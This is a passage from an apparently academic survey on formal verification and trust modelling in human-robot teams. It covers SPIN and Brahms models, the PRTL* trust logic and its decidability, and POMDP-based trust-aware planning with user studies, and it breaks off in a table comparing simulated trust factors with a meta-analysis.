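SPIN ignores the probabilities in the Brahms model. Where the Brahms model would choose randomly between two outcomes, the PROMELA model has two possible next states, and SPIN explores both. The result is the same whether an outcome has a probability of 1% or 99%. Only probabilities of 0% and 100% change it, because each removes a branch.

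Suppose the astronaut decides once an hour for five hours whether to build, with an independent 25% chance of building each time. They would build in all five hours on about one day in a thousand (0.25⁵), and not at all on about one day in four (0.75⁵). SPIN treats these as two of the 32 possible patterns, regardless of how likely they are, and a requirement has to hold in both.

A proof therefore does not depend on a correct estimate of the astronaut's habits. This is a considerable strength, because the 25% figure has no data behind it. However, the check shows what can happen, not how often. If a requirement had failed, SPIN would have produced a run in which the rover let the astronaut down, but an engineer could not have told from that run whether to expect such failures often or rarely. Estimating their frequency requires a probabilistic model checker and measured data on human behaviour.

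### A robot butler and its resident

The rover and its rules were invented for the study, but the rules for the Care-O-bot robot were in actual use. The robot operates in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban house fitted with more than 50 sensors, and follows a database of 31 if-then rules. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) found that these rules matched Brahms workframes closely, mostly one to one. Their model also included a resident who, between noon and six, could watch television, move to another room, send the robot somewhere or do nothing. SPIN verified four requirements in 20 to 31 seconds each. One was that the robot goes to the kitchen if it believes that the resident has told it to.

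The resident was much less realistic than the robot, and Webster and colleagues tried to correct this in their 2016 study. They started from a similar resident with six options, then used sensor records of one person who had lived in the house for four days and 11 hours. The figures below are for the kitchen requirement.

| Model of the resident | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 | 9.9 s |
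| The first 21 hours of the record, replayed exactly | 114,501 | 8.4 s |
| 26 activities in any order, one at a time | 1,122,836 | 107 s |
| 133 combinations of activities, such as eating at the table and taking medicine | 4,470,619 | 872 s |

The replay stops at 21 hours because the full record produced more names than the 255 that SPIN allows in one declaration. It is also a single run, so it tests the model more than the robot. The last version is the most lifelike, and each of its checks took about 15 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 seconds with the simple resident.

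All four requirements held with all four residents. Webster and colleagues conclude that the models together give more assurance than any one of them. They do, but the four are not independent tests, because they share the same robot rules and sensor assumptions. The 133 combinations also come from one person's behaviour over less than five days, so a combination such as falling asleep in the bath with the kettle on is in the model only if this person did it in that time.

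The modellers fix some human choices by hand. When the robot asks whether the resident wants to watch television together, the real interface offers three answers. In Webster and colleagues' example, the modelled resident always says yes, so no run shows what the robot does after a refusal.

A larger simplification is that the study assumes perfect sensors, so every agent believes whatever is true. Brahms separates facts from beliefs so that a model can include an agent that is wrong, but this assumption rules out such agents. The model therefore could not include the case where a sleeve brushed against the cup and made the robot drop it. One requirement is also too weak. The robot is supposed to remind the resident to take their medicine at five o'clock, but the formula only requires that the robot eventually believe the medicine is due.

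### Checking that the robot keeps its teammate informed

If people's behaviour is hard to specify, one can at least check that the robot gives them what they need to do their part. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) did this in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* for a drone that fetches objects while a person works on the information it sends back.

Archibald and colleagues found a gap in Can, the BDI language in which they wrote the drone's program. When an agent can make no more progress on an intention, it discards the intention without recording whether it succeeded or failed, which a person waiting for a package would want to know. They therefore give each task one of four labels (pending, active, success or failure) and add an estimate of progress. A plan with four steps is 75% complete after the third. If that step fails and the drone switches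 to a plan with five steps, of which it has completed two, the estimate drops to 40%. The estimate treats all steps as equally long, so most of the wait may remain when a plan is 75% complete.

Added rules direct the person's attention by giving the drone a new task as soon as it believes something important. For example, if its engine fails, the drone lands and parks. Once it believes it has parked, it takes on the task of sending its position to a teammate who can collect it.

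The model has 44 states, and all the properties hold. A completed task eventually gets the label "success", a blocked one eventually gets "failure", and a parked drone eventually takes on the task of sending its position. The proof covers only the drone. The model does not include the person, so we don't know whether they receive the message, notice it or know what to do about it. One could combine the two approaches by adding an astronaut from a Brahms model who is sometimes too busy to look at the screen.

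### Checking a joint plan before anyone acts on it

The studies so far check a design once, before the robot goes to work. A system could instead check each joint plan when the team makes it, and the team would carry it out only if it passes. A plan for one afternoon involves fewer choices than all possible afternoons, so checking it should be faster. Even so, a check that takes a minute would be too slow during a handover, though it would be fine before an astronaut leaves the habitat.

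In 2025, Konios and Goncharov proposed a system of this kind for disaster response in *Designing and Verifying Computational Models for Human-agent Teamwork in Future Cities*. In a simulator, drones look for trapped people, robots clear debris, and a police officer assigns the work. Before the team acts, the system is supposed to translate the team's joint plan into a Petri net and check it. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. For instance, a token in the place "civilian detected" moves on when a drone broadcasts the location. Konios and Goncharov list nine properties, including freedom from deadlock, and report that the net satisfies all of them.

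The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is thin. Konios and Goncharov report neither the size of the net nor how many plans the check rejected, so it is hard to tell whether it ever stopped a bad one. One of the formulas also fails to express what they take it to mean. They want every assignment to come after a successful negotiation, and they check

G ((queued ∧ slot_free) → F committed)

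This requires the team to commit to a joint plan eventually, and it would hold even if a robot had received its assignment first. Ruling that out takes something like

¬assigned W committed

Another property is that once a path is clear and a civilian's location is known, the civilian is eventually evacuated. This property can hold only in a net where nobody dies while waiting. In the simulator, debris delayed the robots on the San Francisco map, and after 40 steps survival rates were 12% lower there than on the Kobe map.

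Konios and Goncharov also report that their team found civilians 35% faster than manual coordination did and evacuated them 20% more efficiently. Much of this may be due to the drones. In Kobe, the drones found over 80% of trapped civilians in the central districts within ten steps, while police on the ground found about 40%. Measuring what verification adds would require comparing two teams with the same drones and robots, only one of which checks its plans. The human members are simulated too. The design lets a person override the system, but none of the nine properties covers what happens when someone does.

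### An astronaut who says nothing

The astronaut in the 2020 model never starts to build without telling the rover first. Joint intention theory derives a duty to communicate from the commitment itself, but here it is one line in a workframe. Suppose we delete that line and change nothing else:

1. The astronaut forms the goal of building, walks to the site and starts work.
2. The rover receives no message, so it does not come to believe that the astronaut has this goal.
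3. The rover never forms the goal of assisting, and the astronaut carries the tools alone.

The requirement about building now fails, although the rover's program is exactly as it was when it passed.

Webster and colleagues recognise that a real astronaut would not necessarily make the announcement, but suggest that a monitoring system could infer the astronaut's activity from their location and behaviour and notify the rover. The model can represent this notification as the same message. That is fair as long as the monitoring system is always right and on time. However, a system that infers intention from position will sometimes mistake a walk to the building site for a walk past it, and the model omits such errors.

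The method does not require an astronaut who always announces the goal. The modeller could let the astronaut announce it or keep quiet, just as the model already lets them build or not build, and SPIN would search both branches. The rover would then need another way to learn the goal, such as asking when it sees the astronaut pick up a tool, and the check would show whether asking is enough. Each addition makes the model larger, though, and Webster and colleagues already had to cut seven hours from the modelled day.

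## Trust as a degree of belief in a probabilistic logic

The astronaut in the Brahms model never considers whether the rover will come to help. A real astronaut might carry the tools alone if the rover had failed to help that morning. To capture this, a model must represent the astronaut's trust in the rover, and one way is to include it among the astronaut's beliefs. The astronaut then relies on the rover if they believe strongly enough that it can and will help. If beliefs have strengths, a checker can test properties that involve them, such as whether the astronaut ever relies on a rover that is likely to fail.

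### What one teammate believes about another

The best-known theory of this kind is by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. They treat trust as a set of beliefs that one agent holds about another, always with respect to a goal. For a person who wants a cup from a robot, the main ones are:

- **Competence.** The robot is able to hand over the cup.
- **Disposition.** The robot is willing to. For a machine, this means roughly that its program will choose to do it. A robot with an excellent arm that always recharges first is competent but not disposed to help.
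- **Dependence.** The person needs the robot to get the cup (strong dependence), or is at least better off relying on it (weak dependence). Someone who can't leave their bed may need the robot, while someone in an armchair may just prefer not to get up.

Because trust is relative to a goal, the same person may trust the robot with a plastic cup but not with hot soup. The degree of trust also depends on how certain the person is of these beliefs.

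Several researchers have expressed parts of this theory in modal logic, the family of logics with operators such as "believes that" and "intends that", for example in *A Logic of Trust and Reputation* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2010). In these logics, one can derive an agent's trust in another from what the first agent believes and wants. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) point out in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* that this work does not measure trust or consider automatic verification. They propose a logic for both, called PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic).

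### A game with ten dollars at stake

PRTL* models a team as a *stochastic multiplayer game* with a finite set of states. In each state, every player picks an action, and the actions together determine the probability of each next state. Players can be people or robots, and the probabilities can represent chance events such as a gripper slipping.

Huang and colleagues explain their logic with a game about money. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, then either splits the money equally with her or keeps it all.

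| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice 0, Bob 40 |
| Alice withholds | Alice 10, Bob 5 | Alice 10, Bob 5 |

Let p be the probability Alice assigns to Bob sharing. Investing earns her 20p dollars on average and withholding earns her 10, so if she just wants to maximise her average earnings, she invests only when p is above one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If she received 12 dollars instead of 20 when Bob shared, p would have to be above five sixths.

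If Bob also cares only about money, he keeps the 40 dollars. Alice can foresee this, so she withholds her money, and both end up with less than they could have had. Experiments have not confirmed that people play this way. Following the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, Huang and colleagues consider a Bob who also values Alice's trust. Keeping her trust is worth 5 dollars to him, and losing it costs him 20. Sharing is then worth 25 dollars to him and keeping the money is worth 20, so he shares, and Alice is better off investing.

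PRTL* gives each player goals and intentions, so it does not need payoffs. A player may have several goals, even inconsistent ones, but only one intention at a time. The intention determines how the player acts. In the example, Alice is either "active" and invests with 90% probability, or "passive" and invests with 30% probability. Bob is either an "investor", who hopes for more business with Alice, or an "opportunist".

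Runs of the game therefore contain mental steps, in which someone changes a goal or an intention, as well as physical ones. Alice and Bob see each other's actions but not each other's mental steps. A rule called a *guard* can make a mental step depend on a belief. If Bob is an investor, he intends to share when his degree of belief that Alice is active is above 0.7, and to keep the money otherwise. If he is an opportunist, he always intends to keep it.

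The logic separates the intentions a player could form in principle, called *legal*, from those the player would consider, called *possible*. For example, sharing is a legal intention for an opportunist but not a possible one.

### Turning uncertainty about a mind into probabilities

Alice can't see whether Bob is an investor, so the model represents her estimate with a *preference function*, which gives a probability to each goal or intention that another player might adopt. The name is a little misleading, because Alice's preference function describes what she expects of Bob rather than what she would like.

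Alice knows nothing about Bob's character, so she gives "investor" and "opportunist" a probability of 1/2 each. She thinks an investor would share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never would. Her p, the probability that Bob shares, is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Investing would return 7.50 dollars on average, so she would keep her 10 dollars if she were maximising her money. In the model she may invest anyway, because her goal determines what she does.

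Bob starts with a probability of 2/3 that Alice is active. When he sees her invest, he updates it by Bayes' rule:

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

This raises Bob's belief that Alice is active from below his threshold of 0.7 to 6/7, so he shares if he is an investor. He may be wrong about her, because a passive Alice invests three times in ten, and his belief rises just as much when she does.

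Alice learns about Bob only once he has acted. If he shares, she concludes that he is an investor, since she thinks opportunists never share. If he keeps the money, the probability that he is an investor drops from 1/2 to 1/5:

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5

Suppose they play again on the same terms, and Bob's character stays the same. If he shared the last time Alice invested, her p is now 3/4, so it pays her to invest again. If he kept the money, her p is 1/5 × 3/4, or 15%, and she should withhold. But an Alice who maximises her money in each round withholds in the first, learns nothing about Bob's character, and still has a p of 3/8 in the second. She will keep withholding however honest Bob is, much as someone who never lets the robot carry a cup never finds out that it can. Over three rounds, investing first and then acting on what she learns would earn her 31.25 dollars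 on average, compared with 30 for always withholding.

Two players with different preference functions can also disagree about how the same game will end, even if both calculate correctly. Before the game starts, an active Alice assigns a probability of about 34% to both players ending up with 20 dollars, while Bob, if he is an investor, assigns 70%. A person and a robot could disagree in the same way about whether their joint plan will work.

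### Belief, competence and disposition as operators

To find out how strongly agent A believes that ψ will happen, take every history of the game that A cannot tell apart from the real one. For each, work out how likely ψ is to follow, and then average these figures, weighted by how probable A thinks each history is. PRTL* has three operators based on such an average:

- Bel_A ≥ q [ ψ ]: the average is at least q.
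- CT_A,B ≥ q [ ψ ], competence trust: the average is at least q if, in each history, B forms whichever *legal* intention makes ψ most likely.
- DT_A,B ≥ q [ ψ ], disposition trust: the average is at least q even if, in each history, B forms whichever *possible* intention makes ψ least likely.

For an active Alice who has just invested, the three operators give different answers to whether Bob will share:

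| | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

She is certain that Bob is able to share and believes with probability one half that he is willing to. The probability she gives to his sharing is lower still, because it uses her mistaken estimate that an investor shares only three times in four. Her disposition trust instead uses Bob's actual rule, under which an investor who has seen her invest always shares.

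This is odd, since Alice has no access to Bob's rule. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe an alternative definition that uses her estimate instead, which would lower her disposition trust to 3/8. They keep the simpler version because a belief about someone else's trust would otherwise require preferences over preferences. The choice affects predictions of reliance, because an Alice who maximises her money would be indifferent to investing at 1/2 but would withhold at 3/8.

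Trust can appear inside a belief, as in this formula from the paper, written with the symbols used so far:

Bel_Bob ≥ 0.7 [ DT_Alice,Bob ≥ 0.5 [ F share ] ]

In words, Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's trust in his willingness to share is at least 50%. He might reason like this when he decides whether her trust is worth keeping. Trust can also appear inside a statement about time and chance:

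G (bob_richer → P ≥ 0.9 [ F CT_Bob,Alice ≥ 1 [ alice_richer ] ])

This means that whenever Bob is richer than Alice, there is at least a 90% chance that he will eventually have complete trust in her ability to become richer than him. A single round cannot satisfy this once Bob has kept the 40 dollars, because Alice has no moves left.

For a human-robot team, an obvious use is to rule out overtrust. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash in a Tesla on autopilot, which they attribute to a driver who relied on the system too much. With h for the human and r for the robot, one could require

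G ¬(DT_h,r ≥ 0.9 [ F handed_over ] ∧ P ≤ 0.6 [ F handed_over ])

so that the person is never 90% sure of a handover whose real chance is 60% or less. A model of the robot alone cannot express this, and neither can a model in which the person's beliefs are only true or false.

The operators leave out the requirement in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory that the trusting agent wants the outcome, so any outcome can appear in the brackets. In one of the paper's formulas, Alice can trust Bob, to a degree of at least 0.9, to keep the money for himself. Most people would call this distrust, so a modeller who wants trust in the ordinary sense has to add Alice's goal as a separate condition. The logic does formalise dependence, in strong and weak forms. Alice is strongly dependent on Bob if, as she sees it, his choice of intention decides whether an outcome is likely enough. She is weakly dependent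 on him if she expects more from what he is likely to do than from the best she could do by changing her own intention.

The semantics also assumes that nobody changes their mind after B has formed the intention in question. In the handover where the person takes the cup and then lets go, a robot that computed its trust when the person gripped the cup would have wrongly assumed that the person would not change their mind.

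### Why no program can check every formula

The general checking problem for PRTL* is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and every formula.

In the cup model, the robot's belief was either "yes" or "no", which kept the number of states small. In PRTL*, a belief is a probability that depends on everything the agent has observed. If Alice keeps investing, Bob's belief that she is active rises from 2/3 to 6/7, then to 18/19 and 54/55, and never returns to an earlier value. The physical situation repeats, but a checker that includes the belief in the state finds a new state every round.

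An infinite number of states does not by itself make a problem undecidable, since a clever algorithm might find a pattern in them. Huang and colleagues rule this out by using a machine called a probabilistic automaton, which reads letters and moves at random between states as it does so. It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether some sequence of letters brings it to an accepting state with a probability of at least, say, 0.8. The proof goes like this:

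1. Build a game with a single agent who sees the letters but not the machine's state.
2. After any sequence of letters, the agent's belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that this sequence brings it there.
3. Ask whether the agent can ever become at least 80% sure that the machine is in an accepting state. PRTL* can express this question.
4. A program that could always answer it would also solve the problem about the machine, which is impossible.

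The undecidability comes from agents having probabilistic beliefs and never forgetting anything. The proof does not use trust, goals or a second agent. A second proof shows that how an agent's intentions develop is also undecidable in general when guards make those intentions depend on beliefs.

### Restricted versions that a program can check

Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions of the problem that are decidable.

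| Fragment | What one can check | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Several agents' beliefs and trust a fixed number of steps ahead, including beliefs about beliefs | No unbounded "always", "eventually" or "until" | PSPACE-hard, and in EXPTIME |
| PRTL*₁ | One agent's beliefs and trust over an unlimited time | No beliefs about beliefs; no guards; the truth of a belief or trust formula may depend only on which states the agent thinks possible | PSPACE-complete |
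| PQRTL*₁ | Whether an agent becomes certain of a lasting fact | Only one form of formula; no guards | PTIME |

A problem in PTIME can be solved in time that grows at most polynomially with its size, which usually makes larger models feasible. A problem in EXPTIME may need time that grows exponentially with its size. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but the known algorithms for them still take exponential time in the worst case.

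The restriction on guards is a serious limitation because, without them, an agent's trust has no effect on its goals or intentions. The astronaut can lose trust in the rover but can't decide to carry the tools alone as a result. Only BPRTL* allows trust to have this effect. It suits a handover that takes a few dozen steps better than trust that builds up over months in someone's home. Huang and colleagues also consider it the most practical basis for a tool, though they had not yet built one.

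PQRTL*₁ is the smallest of the three, but one of its formulas is useful to a team:

G (ψ → P ≥ 0.95 [ F Bel_r ≥ 1 [ ψ ] ])

Here ψ must stay true once it becomes true. Suppose ψ is "the person has given up the shared goal", and the person does not take it up again. The formula then requires that whenever the person gives up, the robot becomes certain of it with a probability of at least 95%. This is a probabilistic form of the duty to tell one's teammates, and it remains satisfiable even if messages can get lost. This requires the modeller to treat giving up as an event that may happen at certain points, rather than as the result of a guard.

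Huang and colleagues suggest another solution for future work, which is to let agents forget. The problem becomes decidable if agents eventually lose old observations from memory. Forgetting would also make them more like people, who tend to remember recent experiences better. The modeller would then have to decide how fast the modelled person forgets.

### Simpler ways to check trust

Checking a model is easier if it does not derive trust from beliefs about another mind. Nagat Drawel, Jamal Bentahar and colleagues have worked on automatic checks of trust over time, for example in *Transformation-based Model Checking Temporal Trust in Multi-agent Systems* (2022). *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) describes a logic in which a basic statement compares a trust score with a threshold. A separate reputation system calculates the score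 from the agents' experiences with one another. One can then check whether an agent could come to trust another without enough good experiences of it, or whether a group of liars could ruin an honest agent's reputation. This is a sensible way to test a scoring rule, but the results apply to a person's trust only if that trust follows the score.

Other approaches have no degrees of trust. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023) builds a model in three levels, called strategic, epistemic and commitment trust, and verifies each level with a theorem prover and a model checker before adding the next. It leaves degrees of trust to later work. In *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024), an agent trusts a program with a task if it knows there is a justification for the claim that the program does the task correctly. An engineer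 who has seen a proof that a robot's program is correct might trust the robot in this sense, but most people who work next to it will not have seen one.

A later project that shares an author with PRTL* does have a tool. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) study *psychological games*, in which a player's payoff depends on what the players expected as well as on what happened. They implemented methods for solving these games in PRISM-games, a verification tool for stochastic games, and tried them on cases that include human behaviour in traffic.

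The trust game shows why this is useful. Kuipers's Bob loses a fixed 20 dollars' worth of trust if he keeps the money. Suppose instead that he feels guiltier the more Alice was counting on him, and that his guilt is equivalent to losing 30 dollars times her p. If her p is 3/8, keeping the money is worth 28.75 dollars to him, so he keeps it. If her p is 3/4, keeping it is worth only 17.50 dollars, so he shares. Alice's confidence would then help make Bob reliable. The same could happen in a team if a person tries harder for a robot that visibly depends on them.

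### Who supplies the preference functions?

All these results depend on numbers that someone has to supply. Whether Alice should invest depends on her estimate that Bob is an investor with probability 1/2, which nobody measured. If she raised that estimate to 0.7, her p would be 0.525 and investing would pay.

Huang and colleagues reply that preference functions can come from earlier experience, personal preferences or social norms. They suggest giving every possibility the same probability when there is no information, as is usual in Bayesian statistics. The functions can also change during a run as an agent learns more about the others. Researchers have also begun to estimate trust from brain activity and skin conductance, and these measurements could supply the numbers or help validate them.

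The suggested equal probabilities are not fully neutral, because they depend on which possibilities the modeller lists. If Alice also allows for a forgetful Bob who means to share but never does, each of the three characters gets probability 1/3, and her p falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

Learning cannot correct an initial probability of zero. Alice assigns zero probability to an opportunist sharing, so one generous act makes her certain that Bob is an investor, and under Bayes' rule nothing he does afterwards can change her mind. If Bob is an opportunist who shares once to win her trust and then keeps the money in the next ten rounds, Alice will still believe that he is an investor who changed his mind ten times. A modeller can avoid this by giving a small probability to everything the other player could conceivably do, but this makes the model larger.

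The guards also require numerical thresholds. If Bob's threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.7, a belief of 6/7 would not be enough, and even an investor would keep the money. Sensors are unlikely to provide this threshold directly, because a reading of high trust does not show how high trust must be before the person acts on it. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) calls for formal methods based on how users actually understand trust, which would require studies of the people who will work with the system.

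Still, a decision may not require trust to be specified as precisely as it is in the model. If Alice is right that an investor shares three times in four, investing pays whenever the probability that Bob is an investor exceeds 2/3, so she only needs to know whether it is above that threshold. An engineer can do the same for a robot by repeating the check over a range of values and finding where the answer changes. If a requirement holds whether the person's initial trust is 0.3 or 0.9, there is little reason to measure that trust. Collecting data on it is more useful if the answer changes at 0.6 and the users' trust seems to be close to that value.

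## Trust as a hidden quantity that the robot estimates and plans with

The numbers that a logic of trust needs can come from people's behaviour. Many engineers model trust as a single variable, without specifying which beliefs make it up. They fit the variable to records of what people did and keep it if it helps predict when a person will take over from the robot.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, defend this approach as a way to compress the history of the interaction. A person's next action could depend on everything that has happened since the work began, and a robot cannot plan with a history that keeps growing. They assume that one number, the person's current trust, can stand in for that history. On this view, it matters little whether the number is "really" trust. The name can mislead, though, because the variable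 responds only to events the modeller has linked to it, usually the robot's successes and failures.

### Planning around something the robot cannot see

The usual tool is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state and a reward for each outcome, and the robot cannot observe the whole state. Here the robot sees x, the objects on a table, but not θ, the person's trust. Each round has four steps:

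1. The robot chooses an action, such as reaching for a glass.
2. The person sees what the robot is about to do and either lets it continue or steps in. The probability of each depends on θ.
3. The outcome e (a success, a failure or an intervention) may raise or lower θ.
4. The robot updates b, the probability it gives to each level of trust.

The update is

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, e) · P(a | x, r, θ) · b(θ)

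where r is the robot's action, a is what the person did, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The middle factor applies Bayes' rule, so levels of trust that made the person's action likely gain weight. The first factor then allows for the change in trust that the outcome caused.

A plan for a POMDP, called a *policy*, gives an action for every combination of x and b. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the job. It may therefore include an action that brings little reward by itself but reveals or changes the person's trust.

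### Bottle first or glass first?

The following example uses invented numbers. A robot has to clear a bottle and a glass from a table, and the person's trust in the robot is either low or high.

| The person lets the robot take… | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| the bottle | 70% | 90% |
| the glass | 20% | 80% |

The robot never drops anything. It earns 1 point for the bottle, 3 for the glass and nothing when the person intervenes. If trust is low and the person lets the robot carry something, there is a 50% chance that trust becomes high. High trust stays high, and an intervention doesn't change trust. At the start, the robot gives each trust level a probability of 50%.

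If the robot starts with the glass, the person lets it continue with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is worth 1.5 points on average. The bottle then adds 0.81 points, for a total of 2.31.

If the robot starts with the bottle, the person lets it continue with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.8 points. What happens next depends on the person:

- If they let the robot take the bottle, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 56%, and the successful delivery raises it to 78%. The person will then let the robot take the glass with probability 0.67.
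- If they step in, the probability of high trust falls to 25%, and the chance of being allowed to take the glass is only 0.35.

The glass is now worth 1.815 points on average across both cases, which brings the total to 2.615. A robot that looks only one step ahead would pick the glass first, because 1.5 is more than 0.8, and would do worse overall.

So far the robot's estimate has not affected what it does, since only the glass is left after the bottle. Suppose it can also ask the person to carry the glass, and that asking is worth 1.2 points. If the robot moves the bottle successfully, it should take the glass itself, which is worth 3 × 0.67 = 2.0 points. If the person intervenes, it should ask, because trying to move the glass itself is worth only 3 × 0.35 = 1.05. This raises the total to 2.645. Estimating trust along the way adds very little in this example, since nearly all of the benefit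 comes from moving the easy object first.

### Clearing a table with a cautious partner

Chen and colleagues' robot had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, with these rewards:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to online participants, 222 of whom gave usable data. For each object, participants chose whether to intervene, then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. In the fitted model, trust after an outcome e is normally distributed around α_e θ + β_e, where θ is trust before the outcome and the coefficients differ by outcome. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dipped slightly after interventions. Failures reduced trust more when it had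 been higher.

A second part of the model links trust to action. Trust determines c, the person's confidence that the robot will manage the object, and they let the robot continue with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−v)), where v = c · (reward for success) + (1 − c) · (reward for failure)

For the glass, v is zero when c is 0.75, so a modelled person who gives the robot a 75% chance of success steps in half the time. For a bottle, v is never negative, so the person lets the robot try at least half the time, however little they trust it.

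The trust variable improved the fit slightly. The log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit, was −153.4 with trust and −156.4 with a fixed confidence for each object. The model with trust also has more coefficients, and a common rule that deducts one unit from the log-likelihood for each extra coefficient would remove almost the whole gain.

Chen and colleagues then compared the POMDP policy with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. They tested 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, split about evenly between the two policies. The POMDP robot took the bottles first and the glass last, and its teams scored significantly higher in both experiments. Online, the POMDP group stepped in 54% less often than the myopic group for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody in the POMDP group stopped it from taking the can,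 and they stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

This is good evidence that the order matters. It is weaker evidence that estimating trust helps, because a robot with a fixed rule of "easy things first" might have done as well, and the experiments didn't test one. Average trust also developed similarly under the two policies, possibly because an early success with the glass impressed people more than a late one. The robot never failed in these experiments, so winning people's trust carried no risk.

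### When the supervisor stops watching

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) consider a person who supervises the robot instead of sharing the work. The supervisor's map differs from the robot's, so the robot's most efficient route may look wrong to the supervisor. The robot can take the less efficient route that the supervisor expects (an *explicable* plan), or it can take its most efficient route and risk the supervisor seeing this and stopping it.

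The planner uses four levels of trust, each with its own probability that the supervisor will watch the robot. An expected route raises trust by one level. A surprising route also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching, because the supervisor only learns that the robot reached its goal. If the supervisor sees the surprising route, trust stays the same or falls, depending on how strange the route looks. For most settings, the best policy was to take the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient route at the two higher ones.

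Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 students to supervise a robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if the robot failed while they were not watching. The robot followed one of four policies: the trust-aware policy, always taking the route the participant expected, always taking the most efficient route, or choosing randomly between those two routes.

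The average total cost, counting the robot's routes and the time people spent watching, was 156 with the trust-aware policy and 3,170 with the always-expected one. Most of this gap comes from the fourth task, which the robot received only at the highest level of trust. The expected route there had a cost of 500 instead of 19, compared with 8 instead of 6 in the first task, 12 instead of 6 in the second and 17 instead of 8 in the third. With a less extreme fourth task, the trust-aware policy would probably still have a lower total cost, but by a much smaller margin.

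On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the always-cheapest one. These figures exclude everyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, in order to keep only people who had seen enough of the robot. However, the policy depends most on the people who rarely watch.

Participants in this study reported their trust in a questionnaire after every round, so the robot did not have to infer it. Zahedi and Sreedharan left a version with hidden trust to future work. Since these two planners appeared, researchers have fitted models of what happens after a robot fails, simulated whole teams, and included trust estimates in temporal-logic specifications.

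### What a robot can say after a failure

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated hospital where a participant counted medicines while a robot delivered them. In each of 60 trials, the participant either let the robot deliver by itself or steered it by hand. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. After each failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, a combined apology and promise, or a denial.

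Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which is like a POMDP without the planning. It estimates a hidden state from a record of events but does not choose actions. Trust was either low or high. When it was high, people sent the robot alone in every simple delivery and in 91% of complex ones; when it was low, they did so about half the time. The model gives these probabilities for what happens to trust after each event:

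| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person steers by hand | 14% | 0% |

Denial preserved high trust best, and only the long explanation did much to restore low trust. Recovery is slow in this model, taking about 13 trials on average if the small effect of the messages is ignored. A person with low trust sends the robot about half the time, the robot succeeds in three deliveries out of four, and about one success in five restores trust.

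The ranking of the messages is tentative. The model rests on 16 participants, after the exclusion of three who did not seem to take the task seriously. Even if all 16 had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of an apology from that of a promise. As for the fit, the model's estimate rose with people's own ratings of their trust along an S-shaped curve, but Mangalindan and colleagues report no test on new participants. (Ratings and behaviour do not always agree, which is a problem for every model of this kind.)

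Models that update trust only when a task succeeds or fails also leave out much of what happens in between. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron (2026) ran an in-person pilot study with a robot that talked to people without a hidden operator. One version adapted its dialogue and offered help unasked, and the other only answered when prompted. Heron concludes that trust emerges from how the interaction unfolds, within limits set by how well the person and robot can communicate.

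### A simulated team checked against published studies

Experiments with more people and robots are expensive, so *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates teams of two to ten people and robots. Each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100 that changes with the outcomes they see and the messages they receive.

Kalluri varied eight factors one at a time, with 500 runs for each, and compared each factor's correlation with trust to the one in a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Four of the eight correlations fell within the meta-analysis's 95% confidence intervals.

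| Factor | Simulation | Meta-analysis (95% interval) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.59 | 0.60 (0.54–0.65) | yes |
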